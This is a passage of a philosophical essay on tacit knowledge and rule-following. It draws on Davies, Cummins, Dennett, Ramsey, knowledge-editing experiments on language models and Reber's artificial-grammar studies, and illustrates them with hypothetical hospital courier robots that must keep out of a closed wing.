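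Davies's definition is therefore easy to satisfy in unexpected ways. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart inside her and uses it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. When she wonders what will happen to a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, unconscious processes run the experiment on the spare heart and the answer comes to her. The heart's size, layout and muscle each affect a whole class of her predictions, as the axioms of a theory would. On Davies's definition, she tacitly knows a theory of the heart simply because she has a heart to consult. Heal does not think this makes it wrong to speak of a tacit theory, but the example shows that someone can tacitly know how something works without having anything like a description of it.

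### Cut off from the rest of a person's reasoning

Evans denied that tacit knowledge of a grammar is belief. To illustrate his view, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She might refuse the soup, warn her friends, serve it to her enemies, or swallow a spoonful every day to try to become immune. A rat conditioned to avoid the soup only avoids it. Evans held that a real belief must be able to serve many projects. Tacit knowledge of grammar serves only speaking and understanding, so it is closer to the rat's state than to Susie's.

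Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had already drawn a similar distinction. He argued that beliefs are accessible to consciousness and inferentially integrated, meaning that they combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. He called states that help to cause beliefs but lack these features "subdoxastic", or below belief. A linguist might tacitly know a certain rule of English and also believe that if English has this rule, her colleague's theory is wrong. She may still not be inclined to conclude that it is wrong, because her reasoning cannot use the state that guides her speech.

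This isolation would affect how the hospital's robots use new information. If someone tells Robot A that a goods lift opens into the closed wing, its planner can combine this with the prohibition and reject any route that uses the lift. If the state that makes Robot B avoid the wing is subdoxastic, it cannot combine with that information.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* denies that tacit knowledge is any form of knowledge, because it is isolated from the speaker's reasons and from the concepts she possesses. The evidence about loss and revision doesn't establish a connection to either. This is a fair objection to the name, but an engineer can still use evidence about an agent's internal structure to predict what the agent will do.

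Michael Devitt, a philosopher of language, doubts that speakers represent the rules of grammar. He calls this thesis "implausible and unsupported" in a passage that Slezak quotes. Devitt regards competence in a language as a skill, which involves knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is so. In his view, a grammar describes the sentences that speakers produce, and linguistics is not part of psychology.

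Slezak replies that Devitt attacks a position Chomsky never held. Devitt reads "represent" as if speakers had the grammar as an object of thought, somewhat as a picture represents its subject. Chomsky rejected that reading, and Slezak thinks he meant a computational description of unconscious processes. King is more sympathetic to Devitt and thinks Devitt's approach makes it possible to accept Quine's criticisms without giving up Chomsky's kind of grammar.

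Even if Devitt is right, speakers could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires a common mechanism but not a representation of the rule.

### Why Davies thought networks only come close

Davies held in 1989 that descriptions of neural networks as having tacit knowledge are only approximately true. Networks have no list of rules to consult, and his definition does not require one. The difficulty is his third condition, that inputs falling under one pattern must share a form.

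Many networks use distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. As the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky emphasised, these patterns shift with context. A network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" may differ from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". The two patterns resemble each other, but there may be no part that is the same whenever coffee comes up.

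Without a fixed common form, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism handles every input about coffee. The network might process each one slightly differently, but similarly enough to give the right answer nearly every time. A rule would then describe the network's behaviour well, even though no single mechanism corresponded to it.

Smolensky's view of competence was similar. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) presents him as holding that a traditional theory of competence describes an idealised subset of what a network does, but does not explain the behaviour, because the network does not embody the theory, even tacitly. Smolensky compared this with Newton's mechanics, which gives nearly correct results for large objects although the underlying physics is different. The paper contrasts his account with a "rogue" model, in which one of two systems, or one aspect of a single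 system, does embody the theory.

If Davies and Smolensky are right about a network that controls a robot, the rule used to describe its behaviour will have exceptions. The rule does not show where they are, so anyone who wanted to find them would have to study the network.

### Budding's reply for language models

Budding argues that large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, can have tacit knowledge. She illustrates the idea with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might pass all sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one mechanism and all sentences about the Brandenburg Gate through another. The two designs could give the same answers, but changing part of the network would tell them apart, as the effects of a stroke would in Evans's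 test. Changing one memorised answer would affect only one sentence, whereas changing the Eiffel Tower mechanism would affect every sentence about the tower.

To answer Davies's objection, Budding relaxes his third condition. A language model converts each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She thinks inputs with similar meanings need only have similar vectors, not an identical feature, because the model will then tend to process them in similar ways.

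Her evidence comes from experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) edited facts in language models. They first looked for where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored parts of the activity until the answer came back. This method, causal tracing, pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. The researchers suggested that these modules work like a lookup table, in which the pattern for a subject, such as the Space Needle, retrieves information about it.

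They then changed the weights of one module so that the pattern for the Eiffel Tower would retrieve "Rome". If the module was a common cause of the model's answers about where the tower is, the edit should change all of those answers and no others. They therefore measured whether the new answer also appeared for paraphrases of the original sentence and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. Both scores were high but not perfect. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin generated text about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk there.

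Budding calls this evidence preliminary for several reasons. The imperfect scores may mean that some edits missed the common cause, or that the mechanisms for different facts overlap. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the network could succeed about as well as edits at the place causal tracing had identified. The tracing may therefore not locate the mechanism reliably, and a model may store the same fact across several layers. The experiments also used early models, such as GPT-J.

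Budding's relaxed condition also falls short of what Davies required, because closeness comes in degrees and a network may still treat inputs that are close together differently. Budding says that a network that was causally systematic for all inputs would score perfectly. The experiments thus fit Davies's 1989 verdict that a description in terms of tacit knowledge is approximately true of a network. They add a way to measure how good the approximation is for a particular fact.

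### From paraphrases to consequences

Meng and colleagues' main scores come from paraphrases of the edited fact, which are a fairly easy test. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it follows that it is in Italy and that a visitor should bring euros and know some Italian. The remark about the Brandenburg Gate is a consequence of this kind, but it is a single example.

*MQuAKE* (Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, 2023) systematically tested whether language models draw the consequences of edited facts, using questions that required combining an edited fact with another one. The edited models could usually repeat the new facts but did very badly on these questions. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Roi Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also found that editing methods often failed to change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the model's prompt worked better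 than changing the weights.

These failures have at least two possible explanations. The edit may have changed only one of several places where the model stored the fact, which would fit Hase's results. Or the edited mechanism may produce the model's answers about one subject without supplying anything the model can combine with other facts. In that case the stored fact would resemble one of Stich's subdoxastic states.

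Neither explanation shows that language models lack tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. He required one mechanism to produce all the responses that fit a pattern, but did not require it to take part in further reasoning. The results count more strongly against treating an edited fact as a belief. They also show that an edit that works on a dozen paraphrases is poor evidence of what the model will do when a question depends on the fact less directly.

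### One refusal mechanism or four

Suppose the hospital's closed wing has four entrances with red tape across each, and Robot B turns away from all of them. Its network might have one mechanism that responds to red tape anywhere and makes the robot turn. Or training might have produced four separate habits, one triggered by the tape and green door at the north entrance, another by the tape and tiled floor at the south entrance, and so on. The robot would conform equally well either way.

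Engineers could test whether the robot's refusals to cross the tape have a common cause by silencing groups of units in its network, as researchers have done with networks trained on arithmetic. If silencing one group makes the robot drive through the tape at all four entrances, they probably do. If each group affects only one entrance, the robot has something closer to Evans's list of a hundred sentences.

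The engineers would have to watch for the equivalent of Davies's nutrients. Cutting power to the steering motor would also end all four refusals, but only because the robot could no longer turn. So they should check that the robot still steers normally elsewhere. They could also test revision by retraining the robot to pass the tape at the north entrance. If it then starts passing the tape at the other three entrances as well, this suggests a shared mechanism, and it would be a serious hazard if they had meant to open only the north entrance.

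If the hospital tapes off a fifth entrance, a robot with a single mechanism should turn away there without new training, while a robot with four separate habits may not. But one fault in the single mechanism can let the robot through every entrance, whereas a fault in one habit lets it through only one. Tacit knowledge therefore makes an agent's behaviour easier to explain and to predict in similar cases, but it does not necessarily make the agent less likely to fail.

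The engineers would also have to be careful about which rule they attribute to the robot. A mechanism that responds to red tape gives Robot B tacit knowledge of the rule "turn away from red tape". The hospital's rule also covers the goods lift, which has no tape. To have tacit knowledge of that rule, the robot would need one mechanism that produced its refusals at both the lift and the doors. By Davies's third condition, its inputs in both cases would also have to share some feature, other than the tape, that engages this mechanism.

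## Rules built into a mechanism or its surroundings

If a single mechanism turns Robot B away from red tape, engineers may be able to find it in the network. Other agents keep to a rule because of the order in which they act or where they act, and no single part of the agent is responsible. The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", without containing any such advice, may be one of these agents. Opponents could count on chasing its queen around the board. Dennett called the tendency an emergent property of the program's workings, which leaves open how it arose.

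### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In his early-1980s essay "Styles of Mental Representation", Dennett distinguished three ways in which a system can represent something. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, quotes his definition of the first, explicit representation. A system represents information explicitly if it contains a meaningful physical item, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in the functionally relevant place, and a mechanism for reading that item. A copy of the hospital's rules glued inside Robot C's casing would not meet this definition, because it would be in the wrong place and none of the robot's parts could read it.

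A system represents something implicitly if it follows logically from what the system represents explicitly. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears, so it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never derived this. In the same way, Robot A's map and its written prohibition together rule out thousands of routes, most of which its planner will never examine. Chandler doubts that implicit representations explain any behaviour until the system derives them. He seems to be right, because nothing stops the robot from taking a forbidden route that its planner fails to check.

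Dennett's example of tacit representation was a pocket calculator. It explicitly represents the question, the answer and some intermediate results, but it does not look up "2 + 2 = 4" or derive it from stored axioms. Engineers arranged the circuits so that the answers would agree with arithmetic. Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that finds its answers in a stored table. The table's entries would be explicit representations, even though the two calculators could give exactly the same answers.

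Dennett's "tacit" is broader than Davies's tacit knowledge because it does not require causal systematicity, in which one mechanism produces all the responses that fit a pattern. Dennett admitted that he had given the word only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", that is, one based on examples. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave a more detailed account.

### Where the information about the queen could lie

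Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first sets aside a dull explanation of the queen's behaviour. A program's text might not mention queens but might include an instruction to form, in certain circumstances, the goal of bringing out the most valuable piece available. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the running program will form the goal of bringing out its queen. So to find out what a program represents, one has to look at both its code and what it constructs while it runs.

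Cummins assumes that Dennett's program never forms such a goal. He then describes three ways the system could still contain information about the queen that helps explain its play.

A rule can be built into the order in which a system carries out its steps. Cummins imagines a program for finding faults in electrical circuits that always verifies the power supply before it checks the capacitors. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because otherwise it could not have got that far, but nothing in its memory records this. Programmers rely on such information all the time, but it is reliable only if the steps run in the right order. If a technician lets the program skip the power check to save time, it will test the capacitors even when the circuit has no power.

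A chess program's queen could come out early for a similar reason. Suppose the program considers moves with its least valuable pieces first, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it finds no acceptable move. A programmer might choose this order to hold the queen back. But suppose the program also favours aggressive moves, a standard that suits the middle and end of a game. Few opening moves with the lesser pieces are aggressive enough, so the order meant to hold the queen back soon leads the program to consider queen moves.

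Information can also lie partly in the surroundings. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house using only left and right turns and the number of intersections and houses to pass. The directions do not state where he lives, and the visitor could not deduce it from them even if he knew his starting address. Given directions to Paul's house as well, he could not tell whether Cummins and Paul lived in the same place without following both sets, either on the ground or on a detailed map. Yet the directions are wrong if they lead the visitor somewhere else.

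Cummins adds a version of the directions that uses parked cars as landmarks: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." These directions usually work, because the visitor seldom sets out before seven and most of the neighbours have parked by half past six. On an evening when the cars are parked differently, the same directions might lead him to the deli.

The chess equivalent is a program with poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit these tactics in much the same way each time, forcing the program to move its queen to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out is then really the opponent's goal. Against weak players, the same program would presumably leave its queen on its starting square.

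His remaining case is a rule that the system executes. When an appliance will not start, a novice remembers that unplugged appliances do not start, infers that the plug may be out, and checks it. An expert just checks the plug. A repair program could store the expert's rule, "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in", in its memory and consult it. Or the rule could be one of the program's own instructions, which the program would execute without representing it.

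Suppose one of the chess program's instructions is to bring out the queen if it is early in the game. The programmer evidently believed that this was good chess, but Cummins denies that the program believes it. The program only executes the rule, as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". A file containing the instruction may well exist on the computer's disk, but the system that reads it is the interpreter that runs the chess program, not the chess program itself.

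By contrast, the chess program stores the positions of the pieces and the fact that the game is at an early stage, and it can use both as premises in its reasoning. It therefore represents the circumstances its rule is about, but not the rule itself.

An engineer could design a hospital courier in the same way. Its map would mark closed areas, and its planner would be programmed to discard any route that touches one. This courier would have no statement of a prohibition to display, but it would represent where the closed wing is. Closing a different wing would only require updating the map, but letting couriers into closed wings with an escort would require rewriting the program.

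Cummins notes that a system can alter its own rules only if it has them in memory. A courier that executes its prohibition without having it in memory therefore cannot reason its way out of it, which may be an advantage. But it also cannot work out that the prohibition applies to a case its instructions don't cover.

Chandler thinks the program is better described as tacitly wanting to bring its queen out early. On his account, an agent tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about and no internal state represents the goal. This fits a program whose author intended the queen to come out early, but not the one in Cummins's story about the order of moves, whose author was trying to prevent that.

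### Explicit data and unstated rules

Fodor, the target of Dennett's example, could accept most of what Cummins says, because Fodor's own theory allows a system to follow rules that it does not state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computing device must have some of its rules hard-wired. The data, however, must be explicit, because a mental process responds to the form of a symbol and has nothing to respond to if the symbol is missing.

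Chandler quotes Fodor's slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", which means that a thought's content can cause an action only if the thinker explicitly represents that content. Fodor allowed that people believe many things they have never considered, such as that lions do not eat with knives and forks. But he denied that such a belief explains anything a person does until the person explicitly represents it.

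On this view, a courier could obey a prohibition without explicitly representing it, but it could act on the thought that a certain door leads to the closed wing only if it explicitly represented that fact. Fodor's requirement applies only to behaviour that results from thinking, and Robot C avoids the wing without thinking about it. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that much successful behaviour is more like Robot C's, and have looked for examples in devices that control something without a model of it.

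### The governor of a steam engine

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made one such device famous in 1995. A steam engine's flywheel has to turn at a constant speed while the engine's load and steam pressure vary. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to open or close the steam valve, adjust it and repeat.

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a fairly steady speed without calculating anything. The flywheel turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

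Van Gelder argued that the governor contains no representations and suggested it as a model for understanding minds. The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, defends this objection against van Gelder's four arguments.

Van Gelder observed that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that these explanations describe a representation without using the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that the valve linkage could use. Understanding how the governor works requires seeing that the arms register the speed.

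Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough to make the angle represent the speed. Bechtel agrees, but thinks the angle does represent the speed, because the linkage uses it as a stand-in.

Van Gelder then denied that there is a proper correlation at all. When the engine runs steadily and fast enough to lift the arms, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical that satisfies

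cos θ = g / (l n² ω²),

where ω is the engine's speed, n is the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the engine, l is the length of the arms and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A higher speed gives a wider angle. But while the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, and the valve is already responding to their outdated position. Bechtel answers that representations can be late or wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which an instrument for detecting radiation leaks has given nothing but false alarms because there has never been a leak. Its alarms would still represent leaks.

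Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too complex for one simply to stand for the other. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a thing can stand for something and also help to change it.

Bechtel has the better of this exchange if the usual conditions for representation apply. The arm angle stands for the engine's speed, the valve linkage uses it, and it can be wrong. But it represents only the engine's actual speed. No part of the governor represents the speed the engine should have, or the rule that it should keep to that speed. Watt built the rule into the dimensions of the arms, linkage and valve. The governor is thus like Cummins's chess program, which represents the present state of things and merely executes its rule. (Control theorists have theorems that link good regulation to models of the thing regulated,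 but neither van Gelder nor Bechtel argues from them here.)

The governor also depends on its surroundings. The formula includes g because gravity pulls the arms down towards the spindle. On a ship rolling in heavy seas, the spindle would tilt, and the arms would rise and fall with the waves as well as with the engine's speed.

### Catching a ball

A fielder who runs so that the ball's image keeps moving steadily also needs no model, because he does not have to predict where the ball will land. The physicist Seville Chapman published the geometry of this method in 1968.

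Suppose that the ball is flying straight towards the fielder and that air resistance is negligible. Imagine that he sees the ball through an upright pane of glass that he carries at a fixed distance in front of his eyes. The height of the ball's image on the glass is proportional to the tangent of α, the angle at which he looks up. If he is already standing where the ball will come down, then

tan α = g t / (2v),

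where t is the time since the ball was hit and v is its horizontal speed. The image therefore climbs the glass at a constant rate. If the ball is going to land behind him, the image speeds up. If it is going to land in front of him, the image slows down and eventually sinks. So he should run back when the image speeds up and forward when it slows down.

This brings him to the ball because the ball's height above his eyes equals its horizontal distance from him multiplied by tan α. When the ball comes down to eye level, that height is zero. He has kept tan α rising throughout, so tan α cannot be zero. The distance must therefore be zero, so he and the ball are in the same place.

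This fielder still represents something by Bechtel's standard, because some state of his brain has to register how the image is moving for his legs to respond to it. But he does not have to represent the landing place. A gust of wind would spoil a prediction made at the start, but he can adjust to it because he keeps correcting his course. He does have to keep watching the ball, because he steers by its image.

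The method also doesn't account for where he is allowed to run. If the ball is going to land beyond a fence and he keeps its image steady, he will still be running when he reaches the fence. To stop in time, he needs to respond to the fence as well as to the ball.

### Whether tacit representations represent anything

Dennett said that the calculator represents arithmetic tacitly. Cummins, more carefully, said that a system can contain information it does not represent. Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that "tacit representation" is a mistaken name for a disposition.

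Ramsey's job description challenge requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it functions as one in the system. An internal model can meet the challenge. For example, we understand how Robot A's planner finds its way only if we take the lines on its map to stand for corridors. Theorists who speak of tacit representation usually mean that the whole structure of a system, such as the weights of a neural network, encodes the system's know-how. But the structure's only role is to make the system respond in certain ways.

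In his review of *Representation Reconsidered*, Grush (2008) identifies two objections in Ramsey's discussion to treating dispositions as representations. The first is that nearly everything has dispositions, so nearly everything would have representations. The second is that the disposition alone explains the behaviour, so calling it a representation adds nothing. Cummins's rubber band illustrates both points, since it is disposed to stretch when pulled and nobody needs to say that it represents stretching.

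Spitzer replies that tacit representations meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's conditions for representation in general. A representation must carry information about something, and carrying that information must be its function. A swimmer who has learned the flip-turn has information about how to do it, and a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add. The circuits have this function because engineers designed them for it.

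In living things, natural selection can take the place of the designer. A female cricket, for example, finds a mate by his song. The tube that carries sound through her body is tuned to the song of her own species, and each burst of song makes her turn and move towards it. The philosopher Andy Clark saw nothing here worth calling an internal representation, but Spitzer thinks that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

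This reply does not fully answer Ramsey. Spitzer relies on an everyday sense of "information" that she admits is vague. The function of the calculator's circuits is to add, and showing that they also have the function of carrying information about adding requires a further argument. Spitzer also grants that the system does not use a tacit representation as it would an explicit one, but the robot's use of its map is what distinguishes the map from the rings in a tree stump.

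Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, gives another reply, though to Ramsey's parallel objection to states that merely detect something. Ramsey points out that a gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger, and is in the gun for that reason, but does not represent the trigger. (The example is awkward for Bechtel too, since the pin connects the trigger to the cartridge much as the governor's arms connect the flywheel to the valve.) Sprevak answers that a detector can count as a representation because of its wider role. Brain cells that respond to edges may contribute to a person's model of the world, and we may need to treat them as standing for edges to explain why her reasoning about the world succeeds. Some of the states that Ramsey rejects could therefore count as representations. The argument does not obviously apply to the calculator, because its adding circuits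 do not stand for anything in a model.

Grush himself criticizes how Ramsey uses the objection. Ramsey associates tacit representation with neural networks, and argues that psychology is abandoning representation as it turns to network models. But Grush points out that the issue arises for conventional programs too. Cummins's chess program, for instance, executes a rule it does not represent but still has plenty of representations, and a neural network might do the same.

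Ramsey is probably right that the word "representation" adds little in the calculator's case, but "disposition" is not a complete explanation either. Cummins described three chess programs that all tend to bring the queen out early, and each would need a different repair. One needs a new way of scoring moves, another needs better tactics for the centre, and the third needs an instruction deleted.

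### What would defeat Robots B and C

Chandler's account of tacit belief can help find the weak points of such agents. By his definition, an agent tacitly believes that certain circumstances hold if its behaviour achieves its purpose only when they do, and nothing in the agent adjusts the behaviour when they don't. One may doubt that this is belief, but the definition identifies the circumstances an engineer should worry about.

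Robot C's list of distances and turns is like Cummins's directions. It keeps the robot out of the closed wing only in combination with the layout of the building. It also depends on the robot starting from the right place and measuring distances correctly, and on the hospital not closing a ward along the route. If a porter moves the robot's charging dock twenty metres down the corridor, the same list could take the robot through the tape and into the closed wing.

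Robot B executes a rule about red tape. It may well represent the tape, as the chess program represents the pieces, but the connection between the tape and the closed wing exists only in the hospital's practice of taping off closed areas. Robot B depends on staff to put up the right tape at every entrance and on having enough light for its camera, but not on where its dock is.

| Change in the hospital | Robot B | Robot C |
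|---|---|---|
| A cleaner takes down the tape | May enter the closed wing | Stays out |
| The lights fail at the entrance | May enter the closed wing | Stays out |
| A porter moves the robot's dock | Stays out | May enter the closed wing |
| The hospital closes another wing on the robot's route and tapes it off | Stays out of the newly closed wing | Enters the newly closed wing |

The people who make these changes may not know that they affect a robot. The porter who moves Robot C's dock might not know about the prohibition, and nothing in the robot could alert him. The hospital could combine the two designs by giving a robot both a fixed route and a trained aversion to red tape. Moving the dock or removing the tape alone would then not cause a crossing, but renovating the corridor could easily involve both.

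## Human skill that its owner cannot put into rules

Psychologists who study how people keep to unstated rules have to rely mostly on what people do and say, whereas engineers can read a courier's program or experiment on its network to find out why it stays out of the closed wing. Natural languages are hard to study this way because nobody has a complete grammar of English to compare speakers with, and adults have already had years of practice. In the 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided both problems by inventing a small grammar and showing adults examples of it.

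### Sorting strings by an unstated grammar

A grammar of the kind Reber used is a network of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the start to an exit and writing down each letter produces a permitted string. The grammar forbids every other string, so the boundary is exact and the experimenter knows where it lies. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) gives an example that permits MVT, VXM and MTTTVT.

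In his 1967 experiment, Reber asked people to memorise strings without telling them that the strings followed rules. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings into permitted and forbidden ones. They sorted 79% of the 44 test strings correctly but could not report the rules they had apparently used.

Accuracy depends partly on how people study the strings. In a 1978 experiment by Reber and Allen, people who just looked at the strings later sorted 81% correctly, while people who learned each string paired with a city name sorted 72% correctly. Some participants beat chance even when they think they are guessing. *Unconscious knowledge*, a 2011 survey, cites an experiment in which ten people were right 65% of the time when they said they were literally guessing. Their confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy.

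These experiments test fairly directly whether people can find a boundary that nobody has stated to them. People do much better than chance, but Reber's participants still misjudged about one string in five, and a courier with that error rate would be useless to the hospital. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had little practice and saw only permitted strings while learning, so nobody could correct them for accepting a forbidden one. The result about confidence is more worrying, because someone who cannot tell when she is guessing does not know when to ask for help.

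### Rules, fragments or whole examples

Reber concluded that people unconsciously extract rules from examples. If so, his participants had something like the knowledge of grammar that Chomsky attributed to native speakers. But a person can sort strings fairly well without any such rules. She might remember some whole strings and accept new ones that resemble them, or remember which letters occur together and reject strings with unfamiliar pairs.

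Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested whether knowing letter pairs is enough to judge which strings are permitted. They gave some people only a list of the pairs that occur in the permitted strings. These people's judgments did not differ from those of people who had studied whole strings.

Perruchet and Pacteau also compared two kinds of forbidden string. Some contained a pair of letters that the grammar never allows, while others contained only permitted pairs in the wrong places. On a scale where random guessing scores zero, participants scored 22 on the strings with forbidden pairs and only 7 on the strings with misplaced pairs.

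In another 1990 experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, Servan-Schreiber and Anderson put gaps in the training strings so that everyone would divide them up in the same way, as in T PPP TX VS. Participants later accepted half of the forbidden strings that rearranged these groups without breaking them up, such as PPPTXTVS, but only 26% of those that broke up a group. People who knew only fragments could still have rejected some of the rearranged strings, because rearranging the groups creates new pairs where they meet, such as XT. The participants' memory was also imperfect, since they accepted only 70% of the permitted strings they had already seen.

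If people rely on fragments, an average such as 79% is misleading. They will spot some kinds of violation well and others poorly, so their score will depend on which kinds the experimenter includes. A test made up entirely of strings with forbidden pairs would make them seem to have nearly mastered the grammar.

The evidence that people compare whole strings is weaker. Vokey and Brooks found that people were more likely to accept a test string if it resembled one they had studied, whether or not the grammar permitted it. Perruchet replied that similar strings also share more fragments. A 1993 experiment by Whittlesea and Dorken counts against the view that people learn abstract rules, though it does not show whether they compare fragments or whole strings. Participants pronounced the strings of one grammar and spelled out the strings of another. They later pronounced or spelled out new strings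 and said which grammar each belonged to. They tended to choose the grammar whose strings they had studied in the same way. Someone who had extracted the rules should have been able to apply them equally well whether pronouncing or spelling.

In 1992 Perruchet and colleagues explained without rules a result that Reber and Lewis had taken as evidence of rules in 1977. In the 1977 experiment, people studied some of a grammar's strings and then unscrambled the rest. The letter pairs in their solutions matched the frequencies in the whole grammar better than those in the strings they had studied, as if they had gone beyond their examples. Perruchet and colleagues pointed out that this was bound to happen. The scrambled strings were the ones missing from the training set, so correct solutions had to contain many of the pairs that were rare in training. People who had studied only isolated pairs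 produced the same result.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the symbols between training and testing. Altmann and colleagues showed people strings of letters and then asked them to judge sequences of musical tones. Some of the sequences followed the same grammar as the letters, with a particular tone replacing each letter. Remembering that M often precedes T doesn't directly help with tones, but seeing the letter strings still improved people's accuracy by about five percentage points. They must have learned something abstract, though not necessarily much. Shanks and St. John suggest that people may have noticed only simple facts, such as that the first two symbols of a string always differ. In another experiment, switching to new letters doubled the error rate of people who had trained on a single set.

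In 2012 *Chunking or not chunking* reported that most recent studies favoured fragments, but in 2018 *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* found credible demonstrations on both sides. It also explained that grammars like Reber's are a poor way to decide the question because they mainly restrict which letters can follow which, so a list of permitted pairs and triples captures most of their structure.

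In 2020 *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* still described the question as open. *Implicit Learning*, a review of the field's first fifty years by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, describes the original participants as becoming sensitive to the "statistical structure" of the grammar, which is more cautious than saying they learned its rules.

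### When knowledge counts as unconscious

If participants learned letter pairs, it is not surprising that they could not state the grammar, because they never knew it. They might still have been able to say what they did know. Shanks and St. John therefore propose two conditions that an experiment must meet before anyone concludes that people have learned something unconsciously:

- **Information criterion:** the test of awareness must ask about the information that actually improved people's performance.
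- **Sensitivity criterion:** the test of awareness must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

An experiment by Lewicki and colleagues in 1987 shows how easily a study can fail the information criterion. Participants pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. Its positions on four of the first six trials determined its position on the seventh. Over thousands of repetitions, people became faster on the seventh trial, but none of them could report any of the rules. However, the target's position on the sixth trial alone made some positions on the seventh twice as likely as others. A participant could have become faster by noticing this pattern, and the experimenters would have classified her as unaware even if she could describe it.

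Shanks and St. John recommend meeting the sensitivity criterion by giving people the same kinds of cue in both tests. Describing a grammar from memory is much harder than judging a string on sight. When Perruchet and Pacteau showed people letter pairs and asked which were familiar, people recognised nearly all the pairs they had seen. That knowledge was enough to account for how well they sorted strings. Reber and Allen's participants could also give reasons for 821 of 2,000 judgments, and the most common reason was that a pair of letters was or was not allowed.

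Some of what people learn may still be hard to put into words. In a 1989 study by Mathews and colleagues, participants paused during training to explain to an imaginary partner how to recognise permitted strings. People who worked from these explanations sorted strings less accurately than the people who gave them. Shanks and St. John reply that unprompted explanations do not include everything a person consciously knows.

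Reber and his colleagues raised a more awkward objection: unconscious knowledge might make a letter pair feel familiar, so people could recognise it without being able to explain why. Recognition would then not prove awareness. Shanks and St. John reply that discarding recognition tests for this reason would leave only verbal reports, which are probably not sensitive enough. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious*, a 2022 paper on visual search, similarly criticises researchers who take failure on an awareness test as evidence of unconscious learning but do not count success against it. This criticism is fair, but it does not settle whether the knowledge is conscious, and Shanks and St. John admit that they may be wrong to assume that only conscious knowledge affects such tests.

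The sorting task has a related problem. *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning* (2024) points out that the task directs people to look for patterns and rules, so it may encourage the conscious thought that researchers want to exclude. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (Jenkins, Leung and colleagues, 2024) measured reaction times instead, so that participants would not have to make conscious decisions about the grammar. Its three experiments found no sign that people had learned the grammar. Perhaps reaction times are a poor measure, or people need to reflect on the strings to show what they know.

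### The Dreyfus brothers' five stages

A short session with letter strings is a poor model of skills that take years to acquire. In their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that experts in such skills do not apply rules, even unconsciously. On their account, beginners follow rules but gradually replace them with something else as they gain experience. The examples below come from Stuart Dreyfus's 2004 summary, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*.

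| Stage | Driver | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes to second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 | Exchanges pieces whenever the captured ones are worth more than the lost ones |
| Advanced beginner | Changes up when the engine sounds as if it is racing | Attacks a weakened king's side |
| Competent | Chooses to concentrate on speed when leaving a motorway, works out that it is too high, and decides what to do | Chooses to attack the king and ignores weaknesses elsewhere |
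| Proficient | Feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake | Sees at once that an attack is needed, then calculates how to carry it out |
| Expert | Brakes by the right amount without deciding to | Sees both what matters in the position and the best move |

The novice's rules use only things that a person can recognise without having the skill, such as a number on a dial. They work badly because they leave out context. A driver who always changes gear when the speedometer reads 10 may stall on a hill, and an opponent can exploit a chess player who always accepts a profitable exchange. The advanced beginner's maxims are better, but following them requires experience. No list of features defines the sound of a racing engine, for example, so the learner has to hear it.

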